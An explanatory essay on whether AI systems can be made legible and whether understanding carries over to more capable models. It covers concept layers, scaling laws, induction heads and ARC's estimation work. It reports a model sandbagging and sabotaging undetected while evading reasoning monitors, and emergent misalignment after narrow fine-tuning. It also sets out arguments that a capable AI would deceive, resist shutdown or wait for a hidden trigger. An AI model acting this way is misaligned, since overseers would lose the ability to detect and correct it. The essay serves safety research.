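The company Guide Labs applied this idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. When it released the model in February 2026, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) called it the first interpretable model that could trace any token to its input, to human concepts and to its training data. The company's technical report, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how it works. Software collected more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents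 and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. The model is an ordinary transformer until just before its output, where a concept layer splits its internal activity into named concepts, unnamed concepts that it found for itself, and a remainder. Each possible token's score is then a sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose the score for "goal" is 3.6, of which the concept of football contributes 2.1, unnamed concepts 1.1 and the remainder 0.4. Removing the football concept from the layer lowers the score to exactly 1.5. In an ordinary model, nobody could know the new score without removing the concept and measuring the result.

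But the sum doesn't show why the model treated football as relevant. That was determined earlier, in the transformer, which is as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable. They also describe leakage, in which a concept labelled "sports" carries hidden information about gender. The sum would still be correct, but the label would be misleading.

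The company reports that concepts account for about 88 per cent of the model's output scores. That figure includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber named ones three to one, so the share from named concepts may be much lower. Madsen and colleagues considered removing the remainder, which would have raised the figure to 100 per cent, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. This is fairly direct evidence that complete legibility reduces capability even in their design.

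They nevertheless argue that the concept layer worsens performance only slightly, and that the gap doesn't grow with scale. They trained small models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computation, and loss fell at least as fast with the layer as without it. They acknowledge that this comparison favours the layer, because the list of concepts is the same length for every model. It takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer and 4 per cent in the full one. The smallest models therefore perform unusually badly for their size, which makes the improvement from there look steep.

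The full model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is respectable, but those models also learned from different data, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the shortfall is due to the concept layer and how much to using less computation.

Changing the model's behaviour through its concepts was harder than the design suggests. After the main training, strengthening a concept made it more prominent in the text than prompting for it did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the writing scored much lower for quality (0.97 against 1.59). In a later trial, extra training in responding to such changes improved both scores with little effect on other abilities.

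Guide Labs made all these measurements itself, and no independent test seems to have appeared. A forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The concepts do contribute to the output through the sum, which rules out the simplest version of this concern. Leakage is still possible, and an outside team could test for it by checking whether the labels predict what happens when someone changes a concept.

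### Reasoning in words

The most useful legible component of recent models is their written reasoning, which made them legible with almost no loss of performance and, at first, arguably a gain. Developers trained models to write out intermediate steps because this made them better at hard problems, and people could then read the steps. The steps were never a complete record of how a model reached its answer. Claude, for example, described carrying the one in a sum it had done another way. But the steps often revealed what a model was trying to do, and investigators relied on them after the Hugging Face attack.

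Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called models' written reasoning valuable but "fragile". On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning, was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the decrease "substantial" and reported it for most output lengths.

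Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra broke security and safety rules less often overall than the earlier model. It also found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. The evidence is therefore mainly about what Astra could conceal. Even so, a developer that checks for misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning has less reason to be reassured when it finds none, and OpenAI concluded that auditors need other methods as well.

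A change of architecture could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at reports that Astra is a looped transformer. Such a network can pass its internal activity through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in text. The experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily blame it for Astra's lower monitorability.

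If loops give the same capability for less computation, a developer who avoids them to keep the model's reasoning in words needs more computation than a competitor who uses them. This gap grows as opaque models become more efficient, even if the legible model needs no more computation than before. An estimate of the gap therefore needs a date, and researchers have to revise it whenever someone finds a more efficient way to build an opaque model.

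### How to measure the cost

Researchers can compare two models' capability at equal computation, or the computation they need for equal capability. The first can make a large cost look small. Madsen and colleagues found that the loss of their ordinary language models fell in proportion to computation to the power −0.06. If a legible model follows the same curve from a worse starting point, the amount of extra computation it needs to match a black box is:

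K = (legible model's loss ÷ black box's loss)^(1 ÷ 0.06)

Suppose both models have the same data and computing budget, and the black box reaches a loss of 2.00.

| Legible model's loss | Increase in loss | Computation needed to catch up (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 1% | 1.2 times |
| 2.10 | 5% | 2.3 times |
| 2.20 | 10% | 4.9 times |
| 2.64 | 32% | about 100 times |
| 3.03 | 51% | about 1,000 times |

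The last two rows show roughly where weight-sparse models would fall if the formula applied to them, although they learned from different data. The formula also leaves out the lowest loss any model could reach, and near that limit, each gap would take more computation to close.

If developers' computing power quadruples every year, a K of 2.3 puts the legible model about seven months behind, and a K of 100 puts it more than three years behind. The delay stays constant if K does. If the legible model improves more slowly with added computation, K grows and Sutton's argument applies in full. For example, if the legible model's exponent were −0.05 instead of −0.06 and the two models started level, matching the black box would take four times its computation after the black box's budget had grown a thousandfold, and 16 times after it had grown a millionfold.

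K is hard to interpret without a measure of how much legibility the developer gains. Steerling's concept layer requires far less extra compute than weight sparsity, but it explains only the last step of the model's calculation. The total overhead also includes the labour of labelling data and studying circuits.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to train matched pairs of models, one legible and one not, at several scales up to nearly the largest in use. They would compare each pair on difficult tasks as well as on loss. People who had not built the models would then try to predict how each would behave in new situations and after specific changes to its internals. Rudin's view would be right for language models if K stayed small at every scale and people predicted the legible models much more accurately. Sutton's view would be right if K kept rising, or if the legible models were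 no easier to predict once they were as capable as the others.

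## Does understanding one system carry over to a more capable one?

Developers who make a network legible, or spend years reverse-engineering it, learn about a system they intend to replace. A staged programme is useful only if some of that knowledge still holds for the replacement. The knowledge might be a finding about one network, such as the five circles in the small adding network; a research method, such as the way Nanda and colleagues looked for those circles; or a general law, such as the relation between computing power and training error. A method can still work on a new network even when the finding it produced doesn't carry over. For example, the circles would mislead someone studying a network that had learned the "pizza" algorithm, but similar analysis could reveal the difference.

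### What DeepMind assumes

Under the continuity assumption, general AI capabilities grow gradually with the resources that developers put in. Shah and colleagues would still tolerate a sudden gain if it were not too large, and if such gains were neither frequent nor general. For instance, a model that abruptly became excellent at finding security flaws might still be too poor at planning to carry out a long attack. They support the assumption with four claims:

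1. In other technologies that people have worked hard to improve, large jumps in performance have been rare.
2. AI systems' average performance over many tasks has so far improved without large, sudden jumps.
3. Jumps on single tasks do happen, but a model almost never goes from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step of scaling.
4. The specific theories of how a future jump might occur seem unlikely to be right.

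The first three claims are empirical, and the fourth is a judgement about other people's arguments. The historical evidence isn't entirely reassuring. Researchers who searched for sudden jumps in technology found several cases in which some measure advanced at once by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, though they concluded that such jumps were unusual.

There is good evidence that understanding one AI system carries over to a slightly more capable one. In one study, forecasts of broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in computing power were wrong by up to 20 percentage points. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Developers can therefore roughly predict the general ability of their next model, but their predictions for later models will be less accurate.

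All four claims are about what systems can do. For a staged programme to work, researchers' explanations and the reasons a system behaves well must also change gradually as capabilities grow. Shah and colleagues do not argue for this separately. They expect repeated testing to expose any assumption that stops being true, although automated research could leave little time for such testing between generations of systems.

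### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that the safety of earlier systems will say little about the one that matters. His argument has four main premises:

1. Some AI system will eventually generalise far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and could then threaten the whole world.
2. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so abilities learned in one setting also work in others.
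3. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended.
4. A capable system has a reason to resist its developers' restrictions, including any attempt to shut it down.

Nate Soares concludes that an AI system's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, and that the properties that made earlier systems safe will fail just as it becomes dangerous. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

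Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its systems in video games. The systems pursue objectives that people describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes far more capable outside its training, and starts to deceive people and avoid shutdown. The company's observations of the earlier systems were accurate, but the company had not learned why those systems behaved well.

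The first premise is an empirical prediction that nobody can check in advance. Researchers can partly test the second and third on existing models. The fourth is mostly a matter of logic once a system has lasting goals, but whether training produces such goals is an empirical question. Soares's main evidence is again human evolution. People now fly faster and higher than any other animal, but learning about genes did not make people care about spreading their own. That is only one case, and evolution had no designer who could notice a problem and change the methods.

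*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* replies that the human case had causes specific to evolution. One possible cause is culture, an explanation Soares mentions as a common objection. Animals pass on little of what they learn, but once people could teach their children, knowledge accumulated over generations. Language models already learn from much of what people have written, so they may have no similar leap to make. This weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that AI systems will keep the goals their developers intended.

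*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* compares Soares's view that capabilities generalise further than alignment with the opposite view. It traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision people imagine a system having. People can correct a system's behaviour in new situations if they check its work as it learns, but not if it learns mostly by itself. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

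Soares named some evidence that would not reassure him, including models that answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind. Seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without trouble might too, but he couldn't say which thresholds. He admitted that, if he was right, sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late. In a follow-up, he went through current research proposals to explain why he thought people were neglecting the problem.

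Shah and colleagues could be right about capability while Soares is right about behaviour. Suppose a model gets steadily better at recognising when nobody is watching. It might behave well for years because misbehaviour would probably fail, then misbehave once it would probably succeed. Its ability would have grown smoothly, but developers would see a sudden change in behaviour.

### Induction heads in small and large models

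Researchers have followed one finding, the induction head, from tiny models to much larger ones. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again. One attention head has already added information to each token about the token before it, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Ms". An induction head in a later layer attends to the token with that mark and makes "Okafor" a more likely next word. This rule is general, so it works even for a name that never appeared in training.

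Anthropic's researchers first worked out how induction heads operate by studying two-layer models that had attention heads but not the other usual layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then examined 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Every model with at least two layers formed induction heads during a short period early in training, and in the same period became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. Ordinary one-layer models did neither. When the researchers modified the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, the one-layer model went through the same change.

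In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For the largest models, the evidence was mostly correlational because a full set of removal experiments was not feasible. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might also account for most in-context learning in large models, but they warned about extrapolating from small models to much larger ones. Other kinds of heads might form at the same time in larger models and contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

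Something like that seems to be true. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten examples of a task, such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", and then the first word of a new pair to complete. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activity represents the task, here "give the opposite".

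To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the model could no longer work out the task. They then replaced one head's activity with its average activity when the examples were correct. The head's score was the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer, so a rise from 5 to 30 per cent would give a score of 0.25.

In the smallest model, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads did similar damage. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing heads at random, as long as the researchers kept the strongest function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads made the models much worse at the tasks, and the difference in damage grew with model size.

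Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, though the gap shrank as the models grew. The circuit and part of its role therefore carried over to larger models. But the claim that it explains how models learn a task from examples did not carry over, so someone who relied on the small models would have watched the wrong heads in the large ones.

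The early finding still had some use. Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start as induction heads and change during training, while none changed in the other direction. They suspect that the simpler induction mechanism helps a network learn the more complex one.

The method of removing attention heads and measuring the damage carried over better than the finding about induction heads. Researchers could use it on both a two-layer model and one with 7 billion parameters, but they had to correct it because some heads do more than one job, and earlier experiments had given induction heads too much credit for in-context learning. Sparse autoencoders also went from a one-layer model to a production model, although they left much of the larger one unexplained. This is fairly good evidence that methods can still work on larger models, but their results tend to become less complete.

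### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

The best-supported law in the field relates training loss to computing power:

L = a × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and researchers estimate a and α from smaller models. If α is 0.06, roughly what Madsen and colleagues found for their language models, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 13 per cent. According to Shah and colleagues, a 2020 study found such trends over six orders of magnitude.

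The numbers in the scaling law can change. Researchers revised them in 2022, and a different architecture may follow its own curve. Genewein and colleagues also cite cases in which simple scaling laws break down. Even so, no finding about the inside of a network has nearly as good a record of carrying over to more capable systems.

The difficulty is that the risk comes from a model's abilities rather than its training loss, and abilities can appear to jump. Shah and colleagues describe two that went from roughly chance to above 90 per cent: GPT-3's performance on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds beforehand instead of by the result. Hindsight Neglect had been selected in a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Each jump followed an increase in computing power of about tenfold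 or more, so models of intermediate size might have shown a gradual rise.

Some jumps in performance come from how researchers score it. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 80 to 90 to 99 per cent, the score goes from 11 to 35 to 90 per cent. Someone who tracked single tokens would have seen steady progress. But people often care whether the whole answer is right, as with a password. Shah and colleagues add that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump.

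A model's abilities can also change after training. Users may discover a better way to prompt it or connect it to other software, and if the model is already public, many people gain the new ability at once, before anyone has tested it for safety. Developers' knowledge of a system can therefore go out of date before they build the next one.

Singular learning theory might eventually give laws about which solution a network learns, but most of the evidence for it comes from small networks. For now, the laws that carry over best to more capable systems describe average performance and are of little use for predicting what a particular system will do.

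### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Models they trained on comparable harmless data did not do this.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, without giving it any bad answers to imitate.

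The rates depend on the training data and the questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. It used 168 prompts from outside those subjects and collected eight answers to each. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time respectively, so most answers were still acceptable.

Wang and colleagues call the phenomenon surprising because the obvious description of the training, "producing insecure code", is so different from the obvious description of the result, "being generally evil". Someone could have read all 6,000 examples and tested GPT-4o thoroughly without seeing any reason to expect this result. The experiment shows that developers may fail to predict how a system they already have will behave after a brief, narrow change in training. It doesn't compare a small model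 with a large one, but a new generation brings much larger changes.

To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning, picked 1,000 whose activity had increased, and turned these up one at a time to see which made the original model misbehave. The feature with the strongest effect responded to the words of morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better.

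The researchers think that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during its main training. Some of those characters would give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens them and brings out their other behaviour. This mechanism is plausible and allowed a useful prediction. The toxic-persona feature was already more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, but misalignment did not appear in the tests until that share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. However, the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already seen the failure.

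Other internal signs have been less reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, an openly released model, by training it on risky financial advice. Training on 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment and prevent it from returning. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this effect disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. A sudden internal change that earlier researchers had linked to misalignment also did not consistently accompany it, so that finding failed to carry over even to a closely related experiment, let alone a more capable system.

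In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came closer to predicting the effect. They used a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. A staged programme would need similar predictions about a model that doesn't exist yet.

Emergent misalignment gives Soares some support, since a small change in training altered behaviour far beyond the task. But the effect also worked in reverse. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to reduce the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. If good behaviour in one subject spreads to others, something pulls these models towards what developers want, contrary to his third premise. Perhaps this happens only because the models learned from people, who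 tend to be honest in other matters if they are honest in one. The results from Rao and colleagues also give reason not to rely on quick fixes.

### Predicting the larger model first

Researchers could learn more by making predictions from smaller models and then checking them on a larger one. A developer would train several models in the same way, using 1, 10 and 100 units of computation. Before the developer trained another with 1,000 units, the researchers would give an outside body their predictions for it. These would include its loss, its scores on particular tasks, which circuits it would contain, how much removing each circuit would harm its performance, and how it would behave after fine-tuning on insecure code.

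A second team would make the same predictions from the smaller models' behaviour alone, without looking inside them. If the researchers who had studied the internals did no better, their understanding had not carried over in any useful way. The outside body could score each probability p like this:

score = (p − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A team that gives a 90 per cent chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81, while one that gives it 50 per cent scores 0.25. This scoring would reward researchers for admitting when they don't know.

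Shah and colleagues cite a study that predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation. Another found that a single measure of general competence rose smoothly over five orders of magnitude of computation. Performance on individual tasks was often unpredictable even when the average was predictable. Forecasters can improve such predictions by including only problems that every model in the comparison can solve at least once, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but this leaves out any ability the smaller models lack.

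These forecasts are about loss and test scores. The closest example for mechanisms is the work on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues stated a hypothesis and a way it might fail, and Yin and Steinhardt later found roughly that failure. Gao and colleagues' prediction that long lists would cause errors also held in dense models, but those models had similar abilities, so this did not test whether the prediction holds across generations.

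Such an experiment can't rule out a sharp left turn in systems more capable than any yet built, but it could show how quickly predictions get worse as the gap between systems grows. If predictions about mechanisms were good across a tenfold increase in computation but poor across a thousandfold one, developers would have a reason to limit each stage to about ten times the computation of the last.

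## How to test whether builders understand a system

A staged programme needs at least one test of understanding, because developers can't enforce a requirement for moving to the next stage unless they can tell whether they have met it. One way developers could test their understanding is by making advance predictions about the next model. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger proposed that safety standards should examine how well developers understand what kind of model they have and why training produced it, with stricter requirements for more capable models. He wrote that the main obstacle was that nobody knew how a developer could prove they had this understanding.

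Hubinger wanted this kind of standard because he distrusted behavioural tests of alignment. If developers train a model to do as well as it can on a task, the training discourages it from pretending to be weak. But a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims already does well in training, so the training doesn't discourage that pretence. Hubinger says in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that behavioural tests are probably fine for measuring abilities but not enough by themselves for checking alignment.

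He thought a good standard would accept any method of understanding a model, not just mechanistic interpretability. It would also have to require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and it wasn't clear that anyone had yet understood a model that well. He later added that good average results on a narrow set of cases wouldn't be enough, because the worst cases matter most.

Hubinger also tentatively suggested some other tests. Developers might have to correct a fault only by removing training data, without adding examples of good behaviour. This would be hard unless they knew what the model had learned from each piece of data. But each attempt on a frontier model could require a new training run, so the test would need an approximation that takes less compute. Alternatively, developers might have to explain every failure after it happened. Explaining them all would be impressive,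 but this test is safe only while people can recover from every failure.

### Explanations that look right

Researchers' confidence in an explanation is a poor substitute for a test. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used neuroscientists' methods to study a simulation of a simple 1970s computer processor running three video games. When they disabled one transistor at a time, they found some whose loss stopped Donkey Kong but not the other two games. A neuroscientist might have concluded that these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, but each one does a small, general operation unrelated to any particular game. Engineers can see the mistake because they have the chip's design, but nobody has a similar design for checking explanations of what a language model learned.

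Several incompatible explanations can also fit one network. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logic functions and searched for every explanation that passed the usual checks. They found that many different circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that more than one algorithm could fit the same circuit. For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on might check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. Or it might check separately for "only the left" and "only the right". Both methods give the right answer in all four cases, so choosing between them requires looking inside the network, and even that may not be enough.

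In another 2025 study, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose parameters were still random. The resulting features scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability as those from trained models. Bricken and colleagues had seen a clear difference when they scrambled their model's weights, so the automated test may not measure what training adds. Either way, a long list of plausible features is weak evidence that researchers have found what a model learned.

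### Predicting behaviour and replacing parts

Gao and colleagues passed a small prediction test when they foresaw their network's errors on long lists. Hubinger objected that people can often predict behaviour without understanding it, for example by training a similar model and watching what it does, or by getting very good at guessing how text on the web continues. The proposed experiment on successively larger models would address much of this objection by comparing the builders' predictions with those of a second team that sees only the models' behaviour.

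His other objection, which is harder to meet, is that testers can't produce every input that might make a model misbehave. For example, nobody knows the two primes whose product is the 617-digit number RSA-2048. A model could behave well until someone showed it those primes, which it could recognise with one multiplication, and testers can't find out what it would do then. In practice, the trigger would more likely be some sign that the model had real power and that nobody could stop it, which may be almost as hard to fake. Passing the test therefore shows that builders can predict a model's behaviour in situations like the ones they tried, but the dangerous situation may be unlike any of them.

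Another approach is to change parts of the network and see whether the explanation correctly predicts the result. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a strict version called causal scrubbing. Testers start with an explanation of what information each part of the network uses. They then replace a part's activity with its activity on another input that should be equivalent according to the explanation. For example, one neuron in the circuit for closing quotation marks is supposed to record only whether the opening mark was single or double. Testers would run the network on a text with a single mark, but give that neuron its activity from an unrelated text with a single mark. If the network makes mistakes, the neuron must also carry information that the explanation left out.

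Hubinger pointed out that a useless explanation can pass the test. If someone claimed that every part of the model matters for every behaviour, testers would have nothing to replace, and the network's performance would not drop. A commenter replied that Redwood was experimenting with a penalty for large explanations. It had also tried letting an adversary restore the parts labelled unimportant, to see whether the model's predictions changed much. These changes would make passing better evidence that an explanation is correct, but still only for the kinds of input that the testers had chosen.

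### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a network whose algorithm they already know and checking whether a method recovers it. Tracr, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, converts a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. One researcher might write a program that counts repeated letters, convert it, and give the network to a colleague who has never seen the program. The researcher can then compare the colleague's description of the algorithm with the original program to see whether it is right.

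Networks made this way are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench (2024) therefore trains networks to follow a known circuit, which gives them more natural weights. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (2025), also uses ordinary language models. It tests how well methods find the connections that matter for a task, or the place where a model stores an intermediate result. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons at finding intermediate results.

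A method that fails such a test probably isn't ready for anything harder. But passing shows only that the method can find the kind of algorithm people know how to write down. The modular addition network learned an algorithm of that kind, but much of what a language model learns may not take that form.

### Grading an explanation by what it proves

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) graded explanations without knowing the correct one beforehand. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run a network on all of them. This proves the network's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent, but it takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of the network.

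The researchers then worked out how the networks do the task. The attention head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 31 and 30 and the others are much smaller, 31 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 30 gets about 23 per cent, so the network answers 31.

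A proof that uses this explanation can cover many inputs at once, which makes it much shorter. The proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it runs every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into three separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| A fuller account of what the paths do | about 2 million | 70.2% |
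| The same, but treating linked quantities as independent | about 2 million | 34.9% |

To see why linked quantities matter, suppose a network's score is the sum of A and B. When some number in the input is small, A is 0 and B is 10, and when it is large, those values swap, so the score is always 10. Someone who looks at A and B separately, and knows only that each is at least 0, can prove only that the score is at least 0, while someone who knows how both depend on the same number can prove that the score is 10.

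Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, so Gross and colleagues think the guarantee can measure how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that the explanation can come from any method, as long as it describes causes and mechanisms, which is fairly close to the neutral standard Hubinger asked for. A short proof with a tight guarantee would show that the explanation covers nearly everything that affects the network's accuracy.

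Gross and colleagues found that small errors can make a proof's guarantee worthless. They tried simplifying three of the network's weight matrices, each with only a slight loss of precision. They didn't know how the three errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst possible combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. Their networks had a single layer and a single attention head, and a large language model has many more of both. A poor guarantee may therefore reflect a limit of the proof technique, even when the explanation is good.

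### Calculating instead of sampling

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might do better by estimating what typically happens instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, is trying to do this. Testers normally estimate how often a network does something by running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC wants to calculate the same figure from the network's structure.

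ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a model's output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions are all true, each with a one in a million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so testers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each chance separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

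ARC's test is whether such a calculation is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that, with a suitable explanation of the network, a calculation can always pass, and calls this the matching sampling principle. The calculation has to rely on reasons rather than examples. If the network gives the same output on a hundred inputs, the calculation may include those hundred results, but it can't extrapolate from them to other inputs.

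An explanation could also pass just by containing the answer. ARC therefore requires it to work for randomly chosen versions of the question, since a short explanation couldn't list all the answers. Teachers do much the same when they change the numbers in an exam problem.

ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and only an algorithm would use it. Builders who passed ARC's test could predict how often the system would do something, but they might be unable to explain why. ARC would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. That would make a good gate if the estimate were reliable, though someone would still have to define a catastrophe precisely enough to calculate its probability.

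### From 10 parameters to 432

Anyone can try this on ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

One model has 10 parameters and has to pick the smaller of two numbers. When the two are close, it in effect subtracts one from the other and checks whether the result is positive. Its weights make the subtraction uneven by about 1 part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

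ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting, which measures how much an explanation takes for granted. Checking whether a parameter is positive or negative has two possible results, so it adds one bit of surprise. ARC's explanation of the 10-parameter network needed 40 bits: 14 for checks on the signs and sizes of parameters, 4 for comparing pairs of values, and 22 for noticing that two other pairs were almost equal. ARC calls an explanation complete if its total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the network, and thinks 40 is plausibly about right here. For a deep network, an explanation that checked every case separately would need far more bits than the parameters contain, so it would fail the test even if every statement in it were true.

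The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC roughly matched sampling on this network and believes it more or less understands how the network works. The researchers used what they had learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

ARC has not fully understood the 432-parameter network, which takes ten numbers and picks out the second largest correctly 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers found a neuron that tracks the largest number up to a certain point, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. These are useful because when the largest number is left out, the largest remaining number is the second largest. ARC used this principle to build its own 22-neuron network, which was right 99 per cent of the time. But the principle accounts for only about five of the trained network's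 16 neurons, and the researchers couldn't estimate that network's accuracy as well by calculation as by sampling.

This case shows why a test is needed, because many people would have accepted the partial explanation. It makes sense, it covers several neurons, and someone has built a working network from it. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), a talk from the end of August, still described such targets as surprisingly difficult. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so researchers who can't explain a 432-parameter network that does it are a long way from explaining a language model.

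### Networks before training

ARC has done better with untrained networks. In May 2026 its researchers published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, about simple networks with random parameters. Suppose a neuron's input follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with 0. A formula immediately gives its average output as 1 ÷ √(2π), or about 0.399, while an average over 10,000 samples would typically be wrong by about 0.006. The neuron's output no longer follows a normal distribution, so ARC's algorithm also tracks the most important departures from one as it works through the layers.

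In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its advantage was even larger for rare outputs. But it often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers hadn't seriously tried to make it fast on hardware.

The method relies on random parameters. Training creates more complicated patterns, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which of them to track. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had already tried to estimate these probabilities for small trained models. Searching for inputs that produce the rare output worked best. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity was less accurate but still beat ordinary sampling. *Low probability estimation* describes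 how the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks. No version of ARC's test is ready for a production model.

### Finding a planted flaw

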